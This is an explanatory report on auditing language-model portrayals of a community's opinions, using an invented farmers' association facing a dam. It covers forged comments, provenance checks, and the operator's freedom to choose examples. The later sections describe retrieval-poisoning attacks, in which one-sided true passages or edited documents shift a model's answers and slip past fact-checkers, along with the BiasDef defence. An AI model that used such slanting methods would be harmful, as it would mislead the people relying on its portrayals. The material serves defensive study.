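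DeepSeek-V3 picked the community's preferred comment 40% of the time, more often than any other model. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. When models had to estimate how approval was divided among all the comments, the best one put the right comment first only 35% of the time. Lin and Wei also scored how closely each model's ranking of the comments matched the community's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The highest score was 0.17.

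Relying on a single distance can mislead. Jensen–Shannon divergence is another measure of the gap between two sets of shares, and it is 0 when the sets are identical. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest divergence of all 17 models, yet it put the right comment first only 10% of the time, and its rankings had almost no relation to the community's. Near-equal shares for every comment could produce this combination, much as they did for Mongolia.

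Accuracy was also lower in communities with fewer subscribers, which is a concern for an association of 1,200 farmers. Models did better with raw conversations from the community than with a summary of them. But these results apply only loosely to the consultant's system. The models received profiles or conversations instead of preference examples. Reddit also publishes only the difference between votes for and against a comment, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the real shares.

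Some of the error that occurs without an attack may come from instruction tuning, which often made models respond less to examples in the *Spectrum Tuning* experiments. Sorensen and colleagues also gave models a description of the task but no examples, and measured how far their predictions diverged from the real share of people who gave each answer. On international survey questions, the divergence of Google's Gemma 3 12B rose from 0.094 before instruction tuning to 0.270 after it. All three model families matched the real shares less closely after instruction tuning on all six sets of human answers.

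To address this, the researchers used a different kind of further training. They gathered more than 90 tasks, many of which list one person's answers to many questions. They shuffled the answers and trained the model to predict each from the ones before it. The resulting models matched real shares better than the models before any instruction tuning in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in one, with no significant difference in the other 10. They were only slightly better at using examples. Gemma, for instance, predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey with 42.6% accuracy, against 42.1% before the new training and 40.4% for the ordinary assistant version.

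Sorensen and colleagues read the shares from the models' raw probabilities, a method that Meister and colleagues had found makes assistant models look worse than they are. The gap between 0.094 and 0.270 therefore probably overstates the damage to the model's knowledge. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) is designed to separate that damage from the effect of the method. It takes pairs of models from before and after this later training, and has each model simulate individual respondents and also estimate a group's shares.

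Newer assistants can closely match a population's overall answers and still misrepresent its subgroups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with demographic profiles but no examples. When asked for percentages, the Claude models came very close to the overall answers in a US survey, with divergences of 0.011 and 0.017. But all four models greatly overstated how much demographics determine people's answers. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but explained up to about 67% in the models' answers. When Sonnet gave one answer per simulated person, the typical gap between demographic groups was 2.3 times the real one in the US survey and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. Sonnet exaggerated more than Haiku did, although it is the more capable model.

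For the farmers, this kind of error could make a modest difference between large landowners and tenants look like a feud. Real examples reduced stereotyping in the 2024 book test, so real examples from the association might correct the error, but *When Synthetic Users Fail* does not test this.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions*, from January 2026, examined whether models reproduce the links between answers. The researchers tested two versions of a small model, Phi-3 Mini. One received a prompt naming the group, and the other was fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group. Both answered 193 World Values Survey questions on behalf of ten groups. For most groups, the fine-tuned version came closer to the real answers on individual questions.

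Then the researchers checked which answers rise and fall together from one group to another, for instance whether groups that put more weight on family also put more on respect for authority. They scored how well the models' pattern of links matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. The fine-tuned model scored 0.09 and the prompted one 0.158, so the fine-tuned model was worse on the links even though it was better on single questions. Two random halves of the human respondents matched at 0.999, so noise in the survey can't explain the low scores. The calculation used averages for ten groups, so an auditor can't use it to tell whether a model would get the overlap between individual farmers right. The researchers also tested only one small model, and larger ones may do better.

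The most recent study, from October 2026, is more hopeful about carrying opinions over to new questions. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the real shares from about 1,500 US survey questions, keeping some back as a test. On the unseen questions, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. (The 0.22 looks like Meister and colleagues' 0.226, but they are different measures on different questions.)

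Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. Almost every combination helped, but related topics helped most. Training on politics, for example, greatly improved predictions about trust in institutions. The model is tiny and was trained on the answers rather than given them in context, but the results suggest that old answers about water and land will predict views on the dam better than old answers about religion will. The training also made the model worse at a general-knowledge test.

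### A baseline for the farmers

Many of the models in these studies are well behind the leading ones of December 2026, and few of the tests used examples the way the consultant does. Published averages are a rough guide at best, so the auditor has to measure the system actually in use. Suppose the association still has the original forms for 40 old survey questions. The procedure could go like this:

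1. Hide the real answers to one question, let the system choose its usual five examples from the other 39, and measure the distance between its portrayal and the real shares. Do the same for each of the 40 questions.
2. Run every question several times without changing anything.
3. Run every question again with the same examples in different orders.
4. Calculate the error for each subgroup as well as for the whole association.

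The examples should come from the original forms, not the example bank, because any false entries already in the bank will raise the measured error and make the attack look normal. The auditor should also remove near-duplicates of the hidden question and check that the model isn't recalling a published result. Lin and Wei ran a similar check on a task in which models named the community behind a set of votes. GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy when they removed the votes, so it was mostly recognizing the text.

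Each portrayal needs to be compared with a simple baseline. The baseline could give every answer an equal share, use the same prompt without examples, or copy the result of the most similar old question. In the dam case, copying the vote on compulsory purchase (12% yes, 80% no, 8% undecided) gives a result 0.25 from the truth. If the system can't beat these baselines on the 40 hidden questions, there is little reason to use it, even when no one is attacking it.

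The repeated runs show how much of the error is noise. The auditor should measure the distance for each run before averaging. If true support is 30% and two runs give 45% and 15%, their average is exactly right, but an operator who publishes only one of them will be wrong by at least 0.15. Five examples can be arranged in 120 orders, so the auditor will have to test a random selection of perhaps 20. If the portrayals differ much more between orders than between identical runs, the order is a source of error. *When Synthetic Users Fail* made the same comparison for the order of the answer options. Reversing the options changed about 10% of the Claude models' answers to the US survey, compared with 1% to 3% between identical runs.

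Once members have given new answers about the dam, the auditor can measure the dam portrayal's real error and compare it with these results. If nobody has tampered with the system and the dam question is much like the 40 others, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 41. The chance that it ranks worst is then 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. With only nine old questions, the chance is 1 in 10, so ranking worst would be weak evidence that anything is wrong. The similarity of the questions matters because a system may do well on easy questions and badly on divisive ones. The old questions should be about water, land or public works, and some should have split the members.

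Even a good baseline won't expose a small, targeted distortion. Lowering the opposition from 55% to 49% changes the portrayal by only 0.06, and a random survey of 100 farmers would differ from the true shares by about 0.05 on average, just by chance. An auditor is more likely to find a change this small by checking the system's records than by measuring its error.

The auditor should report the error for each subgroup separately, because a correct total can hide subgroup errors, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example. Suppose 80% of the 200 large landowners support the dam and 20% of the other members do. A system that reports 30% for both groups matches the total, but its figure is 50 points too low for the large landowners and 10 points too high for everyone else. The auditor should also publish the number of real answers behind each subgroup's figure. For the 30 tenants, the auditor would need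 to find old answers from nearly all of them or report that the system's error for tenants is unknown.

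## Checking who supplied each example

An auditor who finds an unusually large error still has to check whether the answers in the example bank came from farmers. Government agencies that invite public comments have had this problem for years. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that 18 million of them were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

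### Comments from people who never wrote them

Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that a campaign with broadband industry funding had submitted millions of the fake comments, all in favour of repeal. The Attorney General told WBFO (2021) that marketing firms had used free offers to attract people to websites, then taken their identities and made up comments for them. One of these firms, Fluent, was responsible for about 4.8 million comments, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

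The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported that about 7.7 million fake comments on the other side apparently came from a single college student in California. According to the Attorney General's report, the student used invented names and supported keeping the net neutrality rules.

The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew about the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. A consultant who buys "500 farmers' opinions" from a supplier could also be unaware of fraud. Fluent and two other firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, about 82 cents for each of their false FCC comments.

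In June 2025, air quality regulators in Southern California voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. They had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a firm that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology, reports that agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. But about 250 people also joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, so it is unclear how the vote would have gone without the emails.

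The number of false emails is also unclear. Agency staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their emails and three had no knowledge of them. So anywhere from 3 to 170 of those 172 people's emails could be false. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, also reports that several messages came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign. Takemura also describes a separate campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people said they had never sent the comments submitted in their names.

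California passed two laws in 2026 against faking who contacted the government. One, signed in July, bars organisations that employ lobbyists from contacting state officials under a fake identity, or under someone's name without permission, according to the Assembly Elections Committee's *Elections-Related Measures Approved by the Legislature in 2026* (2026). The other, signed in September and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency. It still lets people use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't send far more than an ordinary person would. Separating impersonation from help with writing seems right, because a farmer with poor eyesight may dictate an answer to a chatbot and approve the result. Proof that AI wrote an answer therefore doesn't prove forgery, and the auditor needs to know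 whether the named person agreed to it.

### What a provenance record can establish

Provenance is the record of who supplied an example, when, under what consent, and what changes anyone made to it afterwards. It can answer four questions:

- Is this a real person, who appears only once?
- Is the person a member of the group?
- Did the person write this text, or knowingly approve it?
- Is the text the same as when the person submitted it?

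A good answer to one of these questions is little help in answering the others. The people whose names Fluent used were real, but they hadn't written the comments. A farmer's neighbour might sincerely write an answer about the dam without belonging to the association. An employee with access to the bank can change a genuine member's "no" to "yes".

### Membership lists and callbacks

The cheapest check uses the membership list. The association mails each of its 1,200 members a letter with a random code, and the survey accepts only answers with an unused code. This keeps out strangers and stops members from answering twice. At $2 a letter, the mailing costs $2,400, and the staff time to correct the list may well cost more.

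The check doesn't work with an out-of-date membership list, because letters go to members who have died or sold their farms, and new members get none. The Polish farming chambers couldn't run the check at all because they did not know everyone they were supposed to represent. Even with an accurate list, someone else in the household may open the letter and answer it.

The people who print the codes are a bigger risk. If 400 members reply, 800 valid codes go unused, and anyone who kept a copy of the list can use them to submit false answers that pass the check. To prevent this, someone other than the consultant should issue the codes, and the association should notify every member whose code has been used, so that members who never answered can complain.

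Callbacks test whether the named person wrote or approved the text. The auditor draws entries at random and asks the supposed authors about them, using contact details from the membership list. (A forger would have supplied their own phone number with the entry.) If a share $f$ of a large bank is forged and the auditor reaches $n$ people, the chance of finding at least one forgery is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

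An auditor who picks 60 people has about a 95% chance of finding at least one forged entry if 5% of the entries are forged, but only a 45% chance if 1% are. This assumes that everyone the auditor picks replies honestly. With five replies out of 172, the Californian agency couldn't draw a conclusion about the rest.

Random callbacks can also miss the entries that matter most, which are the few retrieved and given to the model for the dam question. The auditor should call the people listed as supplying those entries as well.

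### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential proves that its holder is one distinct person without giving the person's name. Designs vary, but a typical one works like this:

1. A person proves their identity to an issuer once, for instance by showing a passport at an office.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number and gives the issuer a value calculated from it. The issuer adds this value to a list and refuses to enrol the same person again.
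3. When the person answers a survey, the phone sends a mathematical proof that its secret matches some value on the list. The proof does not reveal which one.
4. The phone also calculates a pseudonym from the secret and the name of the survey. A second attempt at the same survey gives the same pseudonym, so the operator can reject it. Another survey gives a different pseudonym, so two operators can't link their records.

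Step 3 uses a zero-knowledge proof, a technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Step 4 can be as simple as

$$\text{pseudonym} = H(\text{secret},\ \text{survey name})$$

where $H$ is a hash function. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse, and a small change to the text gives a completely different fingerprint.

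An issuer can use biometrics instead of passports. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before.

An ordinary personhood credential would not show that someone belongs to the association, but the association could issue its own credentials to members only. It would then know who holds a credential but not which answers each holder gave.

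Enrolment takes the most work. Someone has to check every member, help people who have no smartphone or documents, and replace credentials when phones break. Whoever runs enrolment can exclude people or create credentials for members who don't exist. If an operator accepts credentials from several issuers, one person may be able to collect one from each.

Holders can also sell or lend their credentials, or give in to pressure to use them a certain way. But anyone who wants 100 false answers needs 100 people to cooperate, whereas the student in California could supply them alone. This matters because enough duplicate contributors can make a minority look like a majority. For an association that already has a decent membership list, though, posting codes to members would stop most of the same abuse for much less money. Credentials make more sense if members answer many surveys and don't want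 anyone to link their answers.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a text since a particular key holder signed it. The farmer's device keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The device signs an answer by combining the answer's hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the text. If an employee changes "no" to "yes", the hash changes and the check fails.

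The software is free, but managing keys for 1,200 people takes work. Someone has to confirm that each public key belongs to the right farmer, cancel the keys on lost phones and help members who get locked out. If the consultant creates and stores everyone's keys for convenience, the consultant can sign anything in a farmer's name.

Even when the keys are safe, a signature on the answer alone doesn't show which question the farmer was answering. If the farmer signs only the word "yes" in reply to "Do you want a more reliable water supply?", someone could move the signed word to the question about the dam and the signature would still be valid. The operator should therefore include the question, all the answer options, the name of the survey and the date in the text the farmer signs.

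A signature also doesn't prove that the farmer wrote the answer. Campaigners could write it and persuade the farmer to sign, or a relative could answer from the farmer's phone.

### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records of which device or program made a file and what edits followed. A camera or editing program attaches them to the file. They follow an open standard from C2PA, an industry coalition whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. An association could use them for recorded interviews or scans of paper forms.

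Provenance notes work less well for short written answers, because copying a sentence into a web form or taking a screenshot usually loses the note. A missing note is therefore almost no evidence of where an answer came from. A valid note also doesn't show that the person in a recording is a farmer, or that they were telling the truth.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, should make such notes more common, because AI-generated files will increasingly carry information about their origin, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that an amendment extends the act to smaller AI systems and emphasises disclosures embedded in the content. SB 1159 lets agencies check comments with the verification tools the act requires. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy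 and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes these as tools for audio, images and video, so they would not help with 20,000 emails.

### Tamper-evident logs

Valid signatures on every answer in the bank don't reveal that someone has deleted 50 others. A tamper-evident log can. In a simple version, each new entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\ \text{entry}_n)$$

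Changing or removing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the association sends the latest fingerprint to all its members each week, the operator can't quietly rewrite last month's answers, because the new fingerprints won't match the ones members already have.

Many logs use a tree instead of a chain, combining fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. A farmer can then check that their answer is in a log of 1,200 using at most 11 other fingerprints, without seeing anyone else's answer.

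The computing costs almost nothing, but the method needs outsiders to keep the published fingerprints and compare them. If nobody does, the operator can show one version of the log to the auditor and another to the members. A log also preserves false entries along with true ones. It can't show that the operator threw an answer away before logging it, unless the farmer got a receipt and checks it.

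The fingerprints can also reveal private answers. If an entry contains only a known code and one of three answers, someone can calculate all three fingerprints and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry prevents this, provided the number stays secret. The association should store the answers outside the log so that it can delete one if its author withdraws consent. After a deletion, the fingerprint still shows that an answer existed but not what it was.

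### A minimum record for one farmer's answer

Most associations can manage without some of these tools, but they need to record more than each answer. The record below is for an invented member.

| Field | Example | Forgery or misuse it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym for this survey | M-7F3K | A second answer from the same member |
| Membership check | One-use code, checked against the March list by the association's accountant | An answer from a non-member or an invented farmer |
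| Question and options, as shown | "Do you support the dam? Support / oppose / undecided" | An answer moved from another question, or a missing option |
| Original answer | "Oppose. The reservoir would flood my lower fields." | A rewritten or shortened answer |
| Who wrote it, and with what help | Dictated to an interviewer, then read back and approved | An interviewer's summary presented as the farmer's own words |
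| How the member came to answer | Random sample of 100 | Volunteers from a campaign presented as a random sample |
| Subgroup, and how the operator knows | Tenant, from the membership file | A landowner's answer relabelled as a tenant's |
| Date received and place in the log | May 4, entry 212 | A backdated or deleted entry |
| Consent | Water policy only, until the end of next year | Use for another purpose, or after consent has expired |
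| Signature or receipt | Receipt sent to the member by post | A change that the member never approved |
| Later changes | Translated on May 9; name of translator; original kept | A distorted translation, or an unexplained edit |

The record can expose a forgery only if someone checks it against something the forger doesn't control. This is the accountant's list for the membership check and the farmer's receipt for the original answer. A consultant who controls the bank, the codes and the receipts could fill in all eleven fields for a farmer who never answered.

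Some fields rely on contributors' honesty. A farmer who copied a campaign's text may say that they wrote it themselves, and to catch this the auditor would have to look for the same wording in other entries. Survey answers that AI wrote for inattentive members would also pass the check, since the members did submit them with genuine codes.

### Genuine answers that still mislead

Even a perfect record of who supplied each example, with a valid signature, can't show that a farmer meant what they said. Someone who would accept the dam might claim to oppose it in the hope of more compensation. A tenant might say they support it because the landlord is watching.

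A record of who supplied each answer also cannot make the set of answers representative. A bank that holds only the large landowners' signed answers will still make it look as though 80% of the association favours the dam, even though every entry would pass all four checks. The auditor would notice the problem only by comparing the subgroup field with the membership list, where large landowners are a sixth of the total.

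A language model can misread sources even when they are good and come from the right people. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, describes a system in which anyone can trace a party's portrayal back to votes and speeches. The researchers collected votes, speeches, press releases and other documents from 2003 to 2023 for 138 Swiss lawmakers in six parties. The language model GPT-4o mini turned these into a network for each lawmaker, linking documents to the policies they discussed, the lawmaker's votes and the people the policies would affect. Each policy had a label showing whether the lawmaker supported it, opposed it or abstained.

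Each network then supplied the evidence for an AI agent representing that lawmaker. Together, a party's agents formed its "digital twin". For a new proposal, each agent wrote a position that had to agree with the lawmaker's recorded vote. A second model drafted four short statements for the party, the agents rated them, and the best-rated one went back for revision. This process ran for five rounds.

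The researchers compared the generated statements with the parties' press releases on twelve proposals that went to popular votes. They grouped lawmakers into factions by how they had voted, and counted a faction as covered if its agents rated a statement at least 3.75 out of 5 on average. The generated statements clearly covered more factions than the press releases on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats, but on only 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP) and 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party. The comparison favours the generated statements, because the agents that judged them had already given feedback on earlier drafts of them, but not on drafts of the press releases.

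A separate test looked at how well the agents represented the lawmakers. Each agent rated its party's press releases using the old records. The model then rated the same press releases using speeches that the same lawmaker had given on the proposals in question. If the old records captured the lawmaker's views, the two ratings should rise and fall together. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relation, varied a lot between parties:

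| Party | Correlation between the two ratings |
|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 0.68 |
| Greens | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 0.43 |
| The Centre (Die Mitte) | 0.25 |
| SVP | 0.22 |

All five parties had the same kinds of traceable source, but this did not ensure that they were portrayed equally well. The researchers suggest that conservative views may be more varied, or that right-leaning politicians more often describe how things are, while left-leaning ones say what they want done. Statements of what someone wants done are easier to label as support or opposition. The researchers can't rule out bias in the model's training data.

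These numbers should be treated with some caution because a model produced both sets of ratings and no lawmaker confirmed either. A low correlation could mean that the agent was wrong, the model misread the speeches, or the lawmakers had changed their minds. It could also arise if a party's members all felt much the same about its press releases, because small errors would then hide the differences between them.

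The system could also have distorted the lawmakers' statements at several steps. Software read the documents and translated them from German, French and Italian into English. The model merged policies that seemed to be the same and, where a speech had no matching vote, inferred the lawmaker's position. A link to the original speech helps an auditor find such mistakes only if the auditor reads the speech. The farmers' bank should therefore keep the original answer next to every translation, summary and label, as the last field in the minimum record does.

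### Verification and privacy

Unlike Swiss lawmakers, the 30 tenant farmers do not vote or speak in public. They rent their land, possibly from members who support the dam, and could lose their leases if a record proved who they are.

Removing the tenants' names may not protect them. If the 30 tenants live in six villages, each village has five on average, and a record of both village and crop could identify a single person. Checks could then make the answers less accurate, because a tenant who expects the landlord to see the record may say what the landlord wants to hear, or not reply.

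Opponents of SB 1159 raised a similar objection. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that officials would probably have to violate commenters' privacy to accurately identify which comments came from humans. It pointed out that Californians may comment at local meetings anonymously or under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition worried that an agency could declare someone to be an AI and ignore them. The bill's supporters, including many cities and counties, replied that large numbers of automated comments crowd out real people. Both concerns are reasonable, and an association can avoid some of the conflict by dividing the information between organisations.

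For instance, a lawyer whom the tenants trust could check their membership and give each one a random token. The consultant would receive the answers labeled with tokens instead of names, and the lawyer would keep the list of names and tokens without seeing the answers. An auditor could ask the lawyer to contact the holder of a particular token and confirm the answer. This takes a few hours of the lawyer's time, and the tenants lose their anonymity if the lawyer and the consultant compare notes or a court orders both to hand over their files. Deleting the lawyer's list after the audit reduces that risk but makes later callbacks impossible.

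If even this is too dangerous, the association should accept anonymous answers but keep them out of the percentages, because the dam's sponsor could easily submit answers from invented tenants. Anonymous answers can still contribute reasons, such as a fear of eviction that nobody mentioned in the survey, and ignoring them would leave out the people with the most to lose. The association should then state in the published portrayal that the tenants' level of support is unknown.

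### A community's claims on its own data

A portrayal of a community also affects members who never contributed examples, so consent from each contributor isn't enough. Indigenous peoples have made this argument most fully, after a long history of outsiders collecting data about them and using it for the outsiders' own purposes. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and practitioners, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under these principles, data should benefit the people it describes, and they should have a say in how others collect and use it. Those who work with the data should answer to these people and put their rights and wellbeing first. The principles complement earlier standards for open data, which are meant to make data easy to find and reuse but barely cover who benefits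 from it.

For an example bank, this would mean asking the community before collecting anything. A community body could decide which subjects are off limits, who may query the system, and when the operator has to delete the bank. The consent field in the minimum record could hold two permissions, one from the contributor and one from the community. Either could withdraw permission later, since the operator would only have to delete the example to comply.

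A farmers' association can borrow these practices, but Indigenous data governance rests on a people's right to govern itself, which a trade association does not have. In either setting, members may disagree about who holds authority over the data. If the farmers' board favours the dam, it could use its control of the data to keep the tenants' answers away from the model. Communities will have to decide for themselves who holds that authority, but a reasonable rule would let the board refuse a use of the whole bank without letting it withhold individual answers. The log would help enforce this rule, since an outside auditor could count the missing entries without reading them.

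## Choosing which examples the model sees

Even if every answer in the bank is true, the consultant can still choose which ones the model sees. Suppose that 16 of the association's 40 old survey questions concern water, land or public works, and that the results of six of those 16 make the farmers look keen on a dam. If the consultant needs five examples, there are 4,368 ways to choose them from the 16, and in six of those all five examples favour the dam. An auditor who compares those examples with the original survey forms will find no errors.

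### How far the operator can move the result

The examples are only one of the operator's choices. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, lists the decisions that go into a "silicon sample", or set of simulated survey respondents:

| Decision | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Model | Chat assistant or reasoning model; open or proprietary; general or fine-tuned |
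| Model settings | How random the output is (the temperature), or how much reasoning the model does first |
| Grouping of questions | All at once, one set at a time, or one question at a time |
| Personal details in the prompt | Age, gender, country, ethnicity, income, politics |
| Background on the questions | The questions alone, or with definitions and typical scores |
| Number of runs | One, or several with the same or different settings and models |
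| Treatment of the output | Raw scores, or scores rescaled to match known population figures |

Cummins then tested how much the first four decisions matter. The first study simulated 85 real people who had answered questions about whether the world is just and about their gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. The correlation between these people's two sets of answers was 0.26. Across 252 setups, the simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate setup gave 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18.

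The typical setup did reasonably well. Its error was 0.26, compared with 0.24 when half of the real people were used to predict the other half, although that standard is easy to meet with so few people. But an operator could choose to publish a different setup.

The second study repeated part of a widely cited 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, which found that simulated Americans reproduced the links between real Americans' demographic and political answers fairly well. The original match was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Cummins tried 66 other setups, and the 53 that gave usable results had matches ranging from 0.23 to 0.84.

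Cummins warns that without a good basis for these decisions, researchers could arrive at "essentially any result". This slightly overstates the findings, but a range from −0.40 to 0.78 is wide enough to support opposite conclusions.

Both studies simulated people from personal details and survey answers, and neither selected preference examples from a bank, so they don't measure how far the consultant could move the dam portrayal. But selecting examples adds to the freedom the consultant already has in choosing a setup. With 252 setups and 4,368 sets of examples, the consultant could choose from about 1.1 million versions of the input, even without reordering the examples.

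Newer models still have this problem. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three recent models predict how 340 real Americans had answered a question on whether vaccines are safe. Of the respondents, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% were neutral and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that all of them agreed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% disagreed. An operator who wanted the public to look more trusting or more sceptical than it is could get either result by choosing the model.

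Operators can also choose how to measure success. On a second question, about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, Huang and Lee found that more formal prompts made Sonnet's predictions match individual answers better on one common measure. But the same prompts moved its overall distribution of answers further from the real one. If the operator reports only the first result, the change looks like an improvement, even though a portrayal of the group depends on the second.

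### One-sided text from outsiders

If the system retrieves web pages, outsiders can change the mix of true text the model receives. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, tested this on systems that answer contested questions. Their main collection held 4,662 Wikipedia pages relevant to 452 questions, such as whether governments should tighten limits on carbon emissions. For each question, they added 1, 5 or 10 factually sound passages that all leaned the same way. The system then retrieved five passages, and a language model wrote an answer from them.

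To measure the effect, the researchers scored how far each text leans. They took several passages that argue different sides of one question and converted each to an embedding. Because the passages share a topic, the largest differences between their embeddings should reflect which side they take. A text's polarization score is its position along the direction of greatest difference. For 350 passages, ranking by this score closely matched ranking by GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly each passage supported or opposed its question, with an average rank correlation of 0.91.

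The bias caused by an attack is the change in an answer's score when the added passages are present. With this definition, an auditor doesn't have to decide what a neutral answer would be.

The answers moved towards the side that the added passages favoured, and moved further as more passages were added. Three models, including GPT-4.1, shifted by similar amounts, although the prompt included an instruction to evaluate the passages critically. The shift occurred partly because the model receives only five passages, so each added one takes the place of another. Wu and Saxena found that the system lost between 15% and 98% of the relevant ordinary passages it would otherwise have retrieved, depending on how many passages they added. The effect on answers was smaller on two other collections, which had narrower questions, probably because nearly factual questions leave less room to take a side.

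*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker with more access, who can edit documents already in the collection. It scored answers from 0 for opposition to 2 for support. With the edited documents, an answer's stance moved by 0.49 on average, compared with about 0.24 from ordinary variation between runs. The edits affected many questions on the same topic, so asking the dam question in five different ways might not reveal such an attack.

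They also had 54 students use a question-answering service and then rate their own views from 0 to 1. On whether people should become vegetarian, students who got answers slanted in favour averaged 0.61, compared with 0.45 for the others. On whether humans should colonize space, students who got answers slanted against it averaged 0.59, compared with 0.76 for the others. With 27 students in each group, some of the difference could be chance, but both gaps are in the direction the edits were meant to produce.

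These experiments concern answers to contested questions, and none involves describing the views of a named group. "Should the valley have a dam?" has no agreed answer, so a model has to rely on whatever arguments it receives. But there is a correct answer to "What do these 1,200 farmers think of the dam?", and a web page arguing for dams is poor evidence of it. A model might therefore give such a page less weight when describing the farmers' views, at least if the association's own answers are clear.

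### Why fact-checking misses it

Wu and Saxena ran an automated fact-checker on each sentence of the attacker's added passages and of the ordinary ones. In both kinds, it could not judge about 70% of the sentences. Of the sentences it could judge, it labelled 63% as supported in the ordinary passages, compared with 73% in the added passages leaning one way and 79% in those leaning the other. A system that weighted text by its fact-checking score would therefore have given the attacker's passages more weight than the ordinary ones.

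A set of examples can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. "The reservoir would store enough water for two dry years" and "the reservoir would flood 40 farms" may both be true, but an input with five versions of the first and none of the second is misleading. A fact-checker who judges one claim at a time would not catch this.

A varied selection of passages can still be one-sided, because texts on the same side can use quite different arguments and wording, as Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. They added accurate but one-sided documents to a collection covering 210 controversial questions. When these made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a topic, all four models they tested gave answers that leaned the same way as the added documents.

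### BiasDef and its limits

Wu and Saxena also built a defence called BiasDef. An attacker's passages have to be highly relevant to the question, or the system won't retrieve them, and they have to lean one way, or they won't change the answer. BiasDef therefore uses relevance and polarization together:

1. Calculate both scores for each candidate passage.
2. For every possible cut-off in relevance, compare the polarization scores above the cut-off with those below it.
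3. Choose the cut-off where the two sets of scores differ most.
4. Discard everything above the cut-off, and give the model the five most relevant passages that remain.

In symbols, the cut-off is

$$\hat t = \arg\max_t\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\text{scores below } t \;\|\; \text{scores above } t\bigr)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. On the Wikipedia questions, BiasDef reduced the bias in answers by a factor of 5.1 to 8.6, depending on the model. On the other two collections the factors were 4.9 and 2.5.

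These reductions are large, but BiasDef has drawbacks. With 5 or 10 added passages, about one in five of the passages that reached the model was still the attacker's. Even with no attack, the defence lowered the system's score for finding relevant passages from 0.64 to 0.56. BiasDef also makes more mistakes when the attacker's passages are no more relevant than the ordinary ones, because no cut-off then separates them. An attacker could make the passages less extreme to escape detection, though that would also weaken their effect. Wu and Saxena don't offer BiasDef as a general defence, and it isn't designed to catch false claims or prompt injection.

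Using BiasDef on the farmers' own answers could do harm. Suppose the bank holds 300 comments from members, and the 20 that mention reservoirs are mostly hostile, while comments on water in general are mixed. Those 20 are highly relevant and lean one way, which is the pattern BiasDef flags. It might discard them and leave the model with the mixed comments, although the hostile ones are the best evidence of what members think of reservoirs. This has not come up in the published tests, which aimed to protect answers to contested questions.

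Yang and colleagues use a simpler defence that would also work badly for the farmers. Their system classifies each retrieved passage by stance and gives the model two in favour, two against and one neutral. This reduced the lean in the answers at every level of poisoning they tried. But if the model copied the shares in its examples, it would portray the farmers as 40% for, 40% against and 20% undecided. The true shares are 30%, 55% and 15%, so the total variation distance would be 0.15. Using one supporter, three opponents and one undecided member would reduce the distance to 0.10, the lowest possible with five examples.

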